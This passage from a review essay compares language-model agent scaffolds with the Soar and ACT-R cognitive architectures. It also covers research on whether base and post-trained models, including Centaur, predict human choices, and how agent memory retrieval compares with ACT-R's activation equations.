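| Soar | Impasse, then look-ahead in a substate | A rule that the moves are equal | Random choice with no impasse |
| ACT-R | Noise picks a rule | A higher utility for that rule | Library 57% of the time |
| Reason-then-act agent, no memory | The program samples the model's output | Nothing | Same as the first visit |
| Reason-then-act agent with notes | The program samples the model's output | A sentence in a file | Depends on retrieval and on the model's use of the note |

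The agent makes this choice more like ACT-R than like Soar. A language model turns its scores for possible tokens into probabilities with the same exponential formula as ACT-R, with a setting called temperature in place of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. But the shared formula is little evidence that the scores come from similar processes. ACT-R's utilities belong to individual rules and change with each reward, whereas a language model computes its scores from the whole prompt using fixed weights.

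Repeating the task would show the differences between the systems more clearly. Soar's extra deliberation should disappear after one success. ACT-R should get faster gradually as it forms merged rules and their utilities rise. The agent without memory should use about as many tokens on the fiftieth attempt as on the first. Human learning seems closest to ACT-R's here. Laird reports that researchers who tried to model closely how people learn procedures had to modify Soar so that it used a new rule only after learning it several times. An agent that saved one perfect lesson and always applied it would therefore resemble standard Soar more than a person.

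### What newer agents have and lack

A bare reason-then-act loop is easy to criticise, but many newer agents have much more elaborate controls. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison so far. It covers ten old architectures, including Soar and ACT-R; eight families of general software for running agents, such as LangGraph and AutoGen; and forty-two newer systems that each focus on a particular mechanism. Its collection ends on 26 July 2026.

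Fan and Lan accept a claim of similarity only if it passes three tests. The two systems must have matching parts. They must have matching control edges, meaning that the same kind of trigger leads to the same kind of step, as a tie leads to a substate in Soar. They must also share at least one invariant, a property that the mechanism always maintains, such as work in a substate leaving the original problem undisturbed. Shared names, similar diagrams and similar outputs do not count. For example, many agent frameworks can save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state from which a run can resume. A checkpoint is not equivalent to a Soar substate, because no particular kind of failure triggers it and no separate decision-making happens inside it.

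They then grade how deeply the newer system implements the mechanism:

| Grade | What the newer system has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A comparable idea or label | A component named "reflection" |
| D1 | A function that software can call | Commands for using a memory store |
| D2 | Explicit states and components | A stored record of the agent's intention |
| D3 | A trigger that automatically leads to the matching control step | KnowNo, which asks for help when it is uncertain |
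| D4 | Experience that changes how the control works in future | AgeMem, which learns how to manage its memory |

Fan and Lan use a separate scale to record whether the newer system took the mechanism from the old architecture or merely resembles it. In most cases they find no record of borrowing. Engineers facing similar problems seem to have arrived at similar solutions.

Nine of the ten architectures have at least one mechanism that reaches D3 or D4 in some newer system. The exception is Hearsay-II, an early system in which specialised programs posted partial solutions to a shared "blackboard". Even a mechanism graded D4 may have parts with no modern equivalent, and these are mostly links between mechanisms.

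For ACT-R, several newer systems learn from results which memories to store, retrieve or discard, and this earns a D4. Fan and Lan found none that combines activation, retrieval time and the utility of actions in one law. In ACT-R these affect each other: a fact that the model seldom uses takes longer to retrieve, and the delay reduces the reward for the rule that triggered the retrieval, so the model gradually shifts to strategies that don't need that fact. A scaffold that learns what to remember in one component and chooses actions in another doesn't produce this shift.

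Counterparts to Soar's impasse are spread across different systems. PALADIN classifies tool errors and looks up a suitable recovery. Shepherd can return to an earlier point in a run, branch off and try again while keeping the original record. Reflexion uses feedback on failed attempts to change later behaviour. No single system in the review identifies the type of impasse, works on it in a protected substate, returns a result of a defined type, and compiles a rule with only the conditions that mattered. Compiling such a rule has practical value because a lesson in ordinary prose may leave out the conditions under which it is true, and a later run could then apply it where it isn't.

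The timing also differs. PALADIN starts from a tool error, and Reflexion learns after an attempt has finished. Soar's tie arises before any action, and nothing goes wrong in the example of the two doors. KnowNo is closer to Soar, since uncertainty about the next step is enough to trigger it. But KnowNo then asks for help, whereas Soar first tries to work out the answer from what it already has.

Fan and Lan suggest several reasons for the gaps. Separate components usually control an agent's memory, tools and error handling, so what one component learns does not control what the others do. Many agents also store plans and lessons as text, whose effect depends on how a later model call interprets it. Finally, testing a memory component on its own is easier than testing how several components work together. Such gaps can close quickly, though. The review initially listed a sixth missing combination,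 which involved choosing, checking and repairing reusable skills, but removed it because a system called GraSP already had all of it.

The grades are provisional because one coder assigned them and no second person had independently repeated the coding. Each grade also describes the most advanced example Fan and Lan found, which may not be typical. The larger limitation here is that they compare agents with architectures and run no experiments on people. A D4 for memory control shows that a newer system has something in common with ACT-R, but concluding that it also resembles people requires separate evidence.

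### Joining a language model to ACT-R or Soar

Another way to get a human-like loop is to keep one of the old architectures and add a language model. The architectures and language models have complementary weaknesses. In his own assessment of Soar, Laird gives it a "no" for common-sense knowledge and only a "partial" for language. The Soar agent Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions, but it cannot handle unrestricted language and makes little progress without close human guidance.

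*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes three ways for such an agent to draw on a language model. The agent can consult a store of the model's answers, query the model directly and extract structured knowledge from the reply, or run programs that the model writes. *NL2GenSym* (2025) takes the last approach with Soar, using a language model to convert an ordinary-language description into Soar rules. In one example, the rules propose filling, emptying and pouring as operators and attach preferences to them. Soar then chooses between the operators in its usual way. Laird's group has also used language models as a source of knowledge for cognitive architectures. These designs still use Soar's decision cycle, wherever the knowledge comes from.

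LLM-ACTR works in the opposite direction, transferring knowledge from ACT-R into a language model. In the first version of *Cognitive LLMs*, Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (2024) used the factory model described above. In one version of the problem, pre-assembly takes 40 seconds and assembly takes 44, and the task is to cut 4 seconds from one stage while adding as few defects as possible. They ran the ACT-R model for 2,012 decisions and trained Meta's language model Llama-2 13B to predict the ACT-R model's choices.

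On decisions held back from training, the trained model was right 66% of the time, compared with 48% for guessing and 36% for the same language model without the training. Most of the gain over the untrained model could come from learning which answer is more common, because there were only two possible answers and swapping the untrained model's answers would have made it right 64% of the time. The trained model was also far from confident, with an average score that corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 52%.

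Wu and colleagues also used the language model's internal representations to predict both the choice and the strategy behind it (novice, intermediate or expert). Accuracy was 42%, compared with 64% for the choice alone, although some drop is natural with six possible answers instead of two. In a preliminary experiment, adding 240 full records of ACT-R's reasoning steps brought no significant improvement. So the language model learned something about ACT-R's choices, but there is little sign that it learned the process behind them. The finished system has no buffers and no rules competing by utility. It was also trained to predict the decisions of an ACT-R model rather than those of factory managers, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ACT-R model needs more detailed human data.

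Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, asked ChatGPT to convert a simple counting program from ACT-R to Soar and back, with six attempts in each direction. The initial syntax error rate was 67% when translating into Soar and 72% when translating into ACT-R, and all the translations worked after about two rounds of human correction. These rates are weak evidence about current models, since the study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The translations are more useful for showing how the architectures differ. Soar handles impasses and subgoals automatically, so the ACT-R versions needed extra rules for them. In the other direction, a single ACT-R rule that tested several buffers at once often became a sequence of Soar operators. The finished programs all counted correctly, so even programs built on two theories of human thought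 can reach the same answer through different steps.

### Whether Soar is the right standard

If two theories of the mind differ this much, an agent that differs from one of them may still work as people do. This objection applies especially to Soar. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987), in *Soar*, described the ultimate goal of their field as the foundation for a system capable of general intelligent behaviour. Laird also says that Soar's main purpose is to build capable AI agents, while ACT-R's is to model people. A scaffold without impasses might therefore lack a useful piece of engineering without being any less humanlike.

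Some of Soar's features support the objection. Its unlimited working memory makes complex agents easier to build, but Laird accepts that it also makes Soar less likely to reproduce the effects of human short-term memory. Soar can also learn a rule from one success, an ability researchers had to remove when they wanted a close match to people.

But Soar was also meant to model human cognition. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996) called their guide *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, and researchers have used Soar to model people in detail. One model takes the Remote Associates Test, in which people see three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and have to find a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). According to Laird, its results closely matched the relative difficulty of the problems for people, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 (where 1 is a perfect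 fit). However, the model depends mainly on how activation spreads through memory, an idea that Soar took from ACT-R, so it is not strong evidence that people have impasses and substates.

The objection therefore succeeds against the simplest argument from Soar. An agent without typed impasses doesn't necessarily think differently from a person, and adding them wouldn't make it think like one. The objection is weaker against comparisons with ACT-R, which researchers have tested much more extensively against human choices and response times. It is weakest where the two architectures agree despite their different purposes, although that agreement is not fully independent because they have borrowed from each other.

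Of the features that Soar and ACT-R share, step size and learning through ordinary use matter most for scaffolds. Both architectures build thought from actions of about 50 milliseconds, whereas a single pass of an agent's loop may include several paragraphs of reasoning. In both architectures, retrieving a fact or firing a rule also changes the numbers that govern what happens next time, whether or not the agent decides to save anything. In a standard scaffold, repeated use of a skill doesn't change the language model, so anything that lasts has to be stored in a separate memory.

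## The language model at the core: how human its choices are before any scaffold is added

A language model probably makes some humanlike choices even without a scaffold, because the text that a base model learns to predict includes people's decisions, guesses and mistakes. Suppose many forum posts describe a choice between a sure gain and a slightly better gamble, and most of the writers take the sure gain. A model that gave most of its probability to the gamble would predict these posts badly. Training therefore favours probabilities that match what people do, even when it is unwise. Post-training has other aims, such as helpful replies and correct answers, so it could remove some of this resemblance.

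### Scoring a model on real people's responses

The most direct test uses transcripts of psychology experiments. A researcher gives the model the instructions and everything one participant saw and did up to some point, then checks what probability the model gave the participant's next response. In one transcript, a person has to press E if a compound word exists and R if it doesn't. The person correctly presses R for "bunkpunk" and E for "bloodshed", but wrongly presses R for "seaplane". A good model of people would give that mistake a reasonable probability.

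The usual score is the average negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of responses and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response at step $t$. A lower score is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69.

Suppose people can take 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, but 70% of people take the sure points. Three models might score as follows:

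| Model | Probability of the sure points | How often its favourite answer matches the person's | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the population | 70% | 70% | 0.61 |
| Exaggerates the majority | 99% | 70% | 1.39 |
| Maximises average points | 1% | 30% | 3.23 |

The first two models have the same favourite answer, but the second pays a heavy penalty each time someone gambles.

### What post-training changes

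Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, applied this score to Psych-201, a set of transcripts that researchers contributed after a public call. The set covers 208,021 participants, about 25.9 million responses and hundreds of experiments, on subjects from slot machines to grammar and moral dilemmas. They compared base models from three families with public weights (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) with their post-trained versions.

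The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues report the difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The base model's advantage averaged 0.11 over instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, 0.14 over reasoning models, and 0.07 over models that can also process images. These differences are modest, since by convention even 0.2 is a small effect.

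Overconfidence may explain part of the gap, but post-training also changes which answer the model gives the highest probability. Binz and colleagues found that, in experiments with a fixed set of options, this top answer matched people's choices less often after post-training. If post-training had only pushed the top answer's probability towards 100%, as in the second row of the table, the NLL would have got worse but the answer would have matched people's choices as often as before.

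In Qwen, the model family tracked across generations, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models also became better at predicting people over the same generations, so the growing gap doesn't prove that each new assistant is less human than the last.

The loss appears in every domain and is largest for reasoning problems and tasks about language. Binz and colleagues suggest that a base model starts out especially strong on the language tasks because it is a model of human language. On reasoning problems, people rely on rules of thumb that lead to characteristic errors, and training for correct answers may overwrite these. Binz and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which early language models shared many human biases and later, more heavily post-trained ones gave more rational answers. The explanation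 is plausible, although the comparison doesn't isolate which part of post-training causes the loss.

### Describing the person in the prompt

A persona prompt tells the model whom to imitate, and it is the easiest remedy to apply because it needs no training. Binz and colleagues placed a short interview before each transcript, covering the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where these were available. The interview's effect on prediction ranged from $d = -0.02$ to $0.02$. It was no more useful in experiments on development, where people of different ages behave differently.

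One reason may be that the transcript already contains the participant's earlier choices, which probably predict the next one better than age or education does. The finding also concerns individuals, so a persona prompt could still make a thousand simulated answers, taken together, more like those of a thousand people, as some earlier studies found.

### How finished assistants answer

Companies generally don't publish base versions of their leading commercial models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compared such models' answers with people's. They gave 50 models 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning, with questions such as who was to blame for an accident, what a speaker meant, or how an object would move. For each experiment, they used $R^2$ to measure how closely a model's average answers followed people's.

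Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fit the human data best on experiments presented as text, with an average $R^2$ of 0.59. The human reference, estimated by comparing one half of the participants with the other, was 0.93. Gemini being better at the tasks than people is unlikely to explain much of this gap, because in the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 73%.

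The models' answers also vary less than people's, which the averages don't show. In repeated runs on the same question, GPT-5.2's answers had 72% of the variability found among people, Gemini's 38% and Claude Opus's only 10%. In one experiment, people saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35, and only two of eleven thought the program that produced them was likely to produce 41. All three models judged 41 likely on every run, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd. People seem to have weighed that rule against the possibility that the program favours numbers in the teens and thirties.

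Gemini's own repeated answers varied less than people's, but when Wu and colleagues asked it to estimate how a group of people would answer, its estimates were much closer to the human spread. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the median distance from the human distribution was 0.11 for the estimates and 0.29 for the repeated answers.

CogGym also found that larger models fit people better. This is compatible with the widening gap in Qwen, because CogGym mostly compares post-trained models with each other. A large assistant can resemble people more than a small one and still resemble them less than its own base model. But when Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks in *CogBattery*, they found that the larger models were not consistently closer to people.

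In one of these tasks, participants judge whether the current item matches the one shown a set number of items earlier. Like people, the models responded more often to lures, which are near-matches in the wrong position, than to control items. But they also raised far more false alarms than people did on ordinary items. Testing only for the lure effect would have made the models look human-like.

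### The core that a scaffold starts from

Builders normally choose post-trained models for agents because base models don't reliably follow instructions or write tool calls. An agent therefore starts with a model whose choices post-training has made less like people's, and which often repeats one answer where people would give different ones.

Scaffolds may widen the gap because they usually format the model's input with a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Binz and colleagues left the template out of their main comparison because models predicted people's choices better without it.

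We can't infer from these experiments how far an agent will depart from people when it repairs a spreadsheet or writes software. Most of them involve short, simple choices, and the average loss was small. A scaffold could also restore some of the variety, for instance by asking the model to estimate how a group of people would choose and then picking an answer at random from that estimate. The choices would then be more human, but few people make decisions this way.

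### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Post-training can also make a model behave more like people if engineers train it on human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this with Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They added new weights to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained these on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The training counted only errors in predicting the human responses, so Centaur didn't learn to write the instructions or the feedback.

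The scores below compare Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised cognitive models, most of which psychologists designed for one kind of task. The scores are negative log-likelihoods (NLLs), so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
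| Three slot machines, a number absent from training | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the first row, the typical probability given to the person's actual choice rises from about 56% with Llama to about 64% with Centaur. Binz and colleagues claimed that Centaur could predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, and presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

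Their later work with Psych-201 tested Centaur more broadly. On tasks outside its training data, its predictions improved by an average of $d = 0.28$, with a standard error of 0.10. That is twice the average loss from reasoning training, although the estimate is rather uncertain. On CogGym's text experiments, Centaur did worse than the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, with an $R^2$ of 0.42 compared with 0.48. CogGym required answers in a structured data format unlike Centaur's training transcripts, which may have lowered its score. But a model meant to predict behaviour in any experiment should handle a change of format.

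### Did it learn the tasks or a shortcut?

People's choices come in patterns. Someone who has pressed the same key five times may well press it again, whatever the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage came from such sequences. Centaur beat specialised models even when they gave it no task at all, but did worse than those models on other tasks when they removed the history of choices.

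Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed information from the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When only the sequence of key presses remained, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four. It beat them on all four when only the instructions were removed, and again when it was given a false instruction to output J every time, although a model that obeyed would have predicted people very badly.

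The false instruction is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the transcript after it came from a real participant who had never seen it and did not always press J. Centaur had to predict that participant's choices, and a human forecaster would also have relied on the record and ignored the instruction. The test with only key presses doesn't have this problem. It shows that a participant's earlier key presses alone can be enough to beat a specialised model, so beating one is poor evidence that Centaur uses the task as people do.

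But Centaur did use the task to some extent, because it predicted significantly better with the original prompt than with any altered version. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the broader programme was not refuted but that the burden of proof had shifted. This seems fair. Habits are also part of human behaviour, and a model of people should include them.

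A harder test is a closed loop, in which the model's own choices determine what it sees next (the Centaur papers call this "open-loop" simulation). For example, a person might choose between two slot machines for 100 rounds. The first machine pays out more often until round 50, when the odds reverse, and at round 55 the person switches to the second for good. After the first round, a rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only about the switch, but the same rule would never switch if it had to play for itself.

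Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran Centaur on a task of this kind. It predicted a simulated learner's choices better than ordinary Llama did, but adapted less well when it made its own choices. In some runs it never switched, and in others it switched back and forth almost at random. Llama's reversals were more like the learner's. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without warning, Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking with the old rule and by abandoning the right one.

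The evidence is mixed for another slot-machine task, which tests whether people explore more when they have more choices to come. Binz and colleagues reported that when Centaur made its own choices, it earned about as much as people and explored deliberately to a similar extent. Namazova and colleagues measured how often it picked the better machine at each stage and found that the number of choices ahead did not affect this as it does in people. The task was designed to test for that effect, so similar earnings are weak evidence that Centaur chooses as people do.

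### Predicting a choice and explaining it

*Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, argues that even a perfect imitation would leave open how people think. Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, compared Centaur to a digital clock that agrees with an analogue one but works quite differently inside. *Science* magazine's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) reports that his group found Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven. Psych-101 includes a digit-span experiment, so Centaur had learned to predict people's answers on such a task without acquiring the memory limit that produces them. Christian Lebiere, one of the researchers behind the Common Model of Cognition, co-wrote *Not Even Wrong* (2025) with Orr, Cranford and others. It makes a related objection, describing Centaur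 as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, including scans of people doing a task with cover stories absent from Centaur's training. This is some evidence that Centaur and the human brain represent similar information, but many different procedures could use that information.

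Centaur's predictions also accounted for 87% of the variation in people's response times, compared with 75% for Llama's. The times were predicted with a formula that gives slower responses when the model's probabilities are spread more evenly over the options. Centaur performs the same sequence of operations for easy and hard choices, so the formula adds the kind of delay that Pylyshyn rejected.

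The best reply to Bowers is that Centaur can help psychologists find an explanation even if it isn't one. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. They used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation from the data, which was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. In the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. The researchers then tried a weighted average of counting positive ratings and following the most reliable expert, which lowered the score to 71.7.

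*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses Centaur in place of human participants while an AI agent develops theories, and reports that these theories can generalise to real people. Centaur can be useful in this role without thinking as people do, as long as its choices are similar enough to theirs.

The product experiment also shows that predicting people's choices gives only limited evidence about how they make them. A neural network with 70 billion weights and an explicit formula combining two rules of thumb predicted the same choices about equally well, so we can't tell from their scores which is closer to how the participants decided.

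## Memory: how scaffolds store and retrieve, and how people remember

An agent's long-term memory is usually a collection of text entries. The scaffold searches it, copies the best matches into the prompt, and leaves everything else unchanged. Human memory fades, mixes similar things up, and gets stronger with use. ACT-R describes much of this in a few equations that predict what people will recall and how quickly, so memory is the part of a scaffold we can compare with people most precisely.

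### ACT-R's equations

Each fact in ACT-R's declarative memory has an activation, a number that sets how likely and how fast the model is to retrieve it. In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (2004), John Anderson and colleagues write the activation of fact $i$ as

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}$$

The first part, $B_i$, is the base-level activation, which depends on how often and how recently the person has used the fact:

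$$B_i = \ln\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k^{-d}\right)$$

Here $t_k$ is the time since the $k$-th use, and the decay rate $d$ is normally 0.5. At that rate, each use leaves a trace whose strength is one divided by the square root of its age, and the traces add up. The formula comes from research by Anderson and Schooler on how well an item's past occurrences predict future need for it. They found that the formula tracks the log odds of another occurrence. On this account, people forget mainly what they are unlikely to need.

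The second part is spreading activation, which reaches the fact from whatever the person is attending to. Each of these cues gets an equal share $W_j$ of a fixed total, and the strength of its link to the fact is

$$S_{ji} = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

where $S$ is a constant and the fan is the number of facts connected to the cue. A cue with many connections therefore gives each of them less help.

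Two more equations turn activation into behaviour:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A_i - \tau)/s}} \qquad\qquad T_i = F e^{-A_i}$$

$P_i$ is the probability that the fact's noisy activation exceeds the retrieval threshold $\tau$. The noise setting $s$ is typically about 0.4. $T_i$ is the retrieval time, and $F$ scales it so that retrieving a fact exactly at the threshold takes roughly 0.35 seconds.

*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* illustrates the equations by applying them to an experiment that Pirolli and Anderson published in 1985. Participants practised recognising the same sentences, such as "A hippie was in the park", for ten days. Each person and each place appeared in either one or three of the sentences, a number called its fan. With three equally weighted cues ("hippie", "in" and "park"), a sentence whose person and place both have a fan of 3 has an activation about 0.73 lower than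 one where both have a fan of 1. That roughly doubles the predicted retrieval time, and a participant would need over four times as much practice to make up for it. Participants were slower when the fan was higher and got faster with practice, but the fan still made a substantial difference on the tenth day. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.986.

### The score that most agents use

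Engineers generally use a simpler rule, which comes from a simulated town called Smallville. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled the town with 25 characters, all controlled by the model then behind ChatGPT. Each character has a memory stream, a growing list of short sentences about what it has done and seen. When the character has to act, the scaffold gives every entry a score:

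$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

- **Recency** is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the entry.
- **Importance** is the language model's own rating from 1 to 10, made when the entry is new. Cleaning a room gets a 2, and asking a crush out on a date gets an 8.
- **Relevance** compares the entry with the current situation. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

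The scaffold rescales each of the three scores to between 0 and 1, adds them with equal weight, and puts as many of the highest-scoring entries into the prompt as will fit. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), this works well enough that most retrieval-based memories still use it.

The recency score looks like a simplified base-level activation, but it depends only on an item's last use. An item used 1, 10 and 100 hours ago has a base-level activation of $\ln(1 + 0.316 + 0.1) = 0.35$, while an item used once, 1 hour ago, has $\ln(1) = 0$. Both have a recency score of 0.995.

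| Item | Activation now | Recency now | Activation 99 hours later | Recency 99 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used 1, 10 and 100 hours ago | 0.35 | 0.995 | −1.32 | 0.61 |
| Used 1 hour ago | 0 | 0.995 | −2.30 | 0.61 |

If the threshold is 0 and the context adds nothing, ACT-R now has a 70% chance of retrieving the first item and a 50% chance of retrieving the second. If nobody uses either item for another 99 hours, the chances drop to about 3.5% and 0.3%. The earlier practice matters more as time passes, which is familiar to anyone who has crammed for an exam. (Measuring time in seconds would lower all the activations by the same amount and leave the gaps unchanged.)

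Frequency can still affect a Smallville character, because an event that happens ten times leaves ten entries in the stream, and together they can crowd other memories out of the prompt. But retrieving an entry only overwrites its time of last access, whereas in ACT-R each retrieval adds a new trace to the old ones.

ACT-R traces and the recency score also decay differently. An ACT-R trace loses half its strength between the first hour and the fourth, and half of the remainder by the sixteenth. After a year it still has about 1% of its one-hour strength. The recency score loses 0.5% every hour, so it halves about every six days and is practically zero after a year. Human forgetting follows the ACT-R pattern more closely, and Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999) describe evidence that response times also follow a power function of the delay.

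### What the believability study measured

Park and colleagues tested their design by interviewing the characters at the end of two simulated days. They asked questions such as "Who is running for mayor?" and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. The answers came from the full system, three reduced versions of it, and crowdworkers writing in the character's voice. The raters could replay the character's life and read its whole memory stream.

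| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.9 |
| No reflections (general conclusions drawn from memories) | 26.9 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.6 |
| Crowdworkers | 23.0 |
| No access to the memory stream | 21.2 |

The reduced versions show that access to the memory stream made the answers more believable. The result for the crowdworkers is easier to overinterpret. Park and colleagues intended the crowdworkers only as a basic standard of competence, and they were playing a role after watching a replay. Nobody measured what a person would remember after living through those two days, so the study compares how believable the answers seemed and provides little evidence about how memory works.

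The errors are more informative. A character named Tom was sure he had to discuss the election at a party but unsure whether there was a party, because the scaffold had retrieved the memory of his plan but not the memory of the party itself. Another character, Yuriko, said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. People also fill gaps in their memories with general knowledge, but they would be unlikely to think a neighbour had written an eighteenth-century book. That information came from the language model's weights, which the memory stream does not control.

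### Forgetting

Some comparisons between agent memory and human memory rest only on a shared name. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) counts the data loader, a routine that feeds input to a program, as an agent's "sensory memory". *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) more or less acknowledges the problem when it describes current agent memory as borrowing "cognitive science labels".

Other systems use mathematical models of human memory. The forgetting engine in *Memory Bear AI* (2025) combines ACT-R's base-level activation with the forgetting curve of the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. An item whose activation drops below a threshold enters a "pending-forget" state. In ACT-R, an item below the threshold is only hard to retrieve, and random noise or a good cue can still bring it back, as when someone visits their old school and recalls a classmate's name.

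Engineers mostly add forgetting to save space and keep search accurate. *FadeMem* (2026) calls its forgetting "biologically-inspired" and supports it with better retrieval and 45% less storage. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft design with six mechanisms named after human ones, including sleep-phase consolidation. On a set of 13,000 software issues, merging duplicates reduced the store by 58%, and 97.2% of what remained was worth keeping. On a test of long personal chats, the system answered 70.1% of questions correctly, compared with 71.2% when nothing was forgotten. These results are good reasons to use the design, but a memory that forgot the same things as people might well do worse on both tests.

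ACT-R is itself an imperfect standard for human forgetting. People remember material better when they space out their study, and *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) points out that the standard equation misses this. Three sessions packed together 100 hours ago give an activation of −1.20, while sessions 100, 150 and 200 hours ago give −1.38, so the equation predicts better recall after cramming. Proposed repairs change how fast each trace decays or how much weight it gets. Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter also had to modify the retention equation when they modelled how people learn and forget a 14-part spreadsheet task.

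Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, counted about 1,000 publications on ACT-R but found that none of 15 recent journal papers had judged a model by the probability it gave to people's actual responses. Most used looser measures such as correlations. A scaffold that departs from ACT-R's equations therefore isn't necessarily unlike people, though a rule that considers only the last use is further from the human data than any of the proposed repairs.

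### Interference

People often fail to recall something because related memories compete with it. *SYNAPSE* (2026) models this competition in an agent's memory by linking entries in a graph. A query activates a few entries, and activation spreads along the links. An entry with many links passes less activation along each one, an idea taken from ACT-R. *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (2026) uses a similar penalty but divides by the number of links, whereas ACT-R subtracts the logarithm of that number. When a person recalls a fact, it becomes easier to recall next time, but retrieval in this system leaves the memory unchanged, so only other processes can make an entry easier to retrieve.

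Spreading activation is useful to an agent because it can find an entry that shares no words with the query. But in these systems retrieval ends with a ranked list. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) criticises SYNAPSE because the entries it retrieves cannot become new cues. People often use one memory as a cue for the next, as when a street reminds them of a shop and the shop reminds them of the person who worked there.

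An agent can also use ACT-R itself. In *Personalized Interactions With a Social Robot*, Sievers and Russwinkel store a robot's experiences with people in ACT-R's declarative memory and use a language model for the conversation.

Even if the search is perfect, the language model still has to use what the scaffold retrieves, and at this stage it shows some humanlike interference. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave models lists of facts such as "The lawyer is in the park", then asked yes-or-no questions about them. The models showed a fan effect. In an extended test with fans of up to 20, they almost always recognised the facts they had been given, but as the fan grew they accepted more false ones that recombined a familiar person with a familiar place. Like people, they also falsely remembered words that were absent from a list but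 related to the words on it.

The models differed from people in two other effects. They did not remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and meaningless words impaired their performance less than they impair people's. List length may be a third difference, although Cao, Schooler and Zafarani count it as a match. The models did worse on longer lists, but the same researchers explain that list length has little or no effect on human recognition in carefully controlled experiments.

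Old information can interfere with new information in the same way. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested how well models with between 0.6 billion and more than 600 billion weights could retrieve the right item from among outdated ones. Each doubling of the interference lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The decline showed no sign of levelling off and did not depend on how much text the model could take in. A scaffold that keeps every past value of a spreadsheet cell in the prompt could therefore make the current value harder to find, and outdated reasoning notes may cause similar trouble.

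### Limited capacity without forgetting

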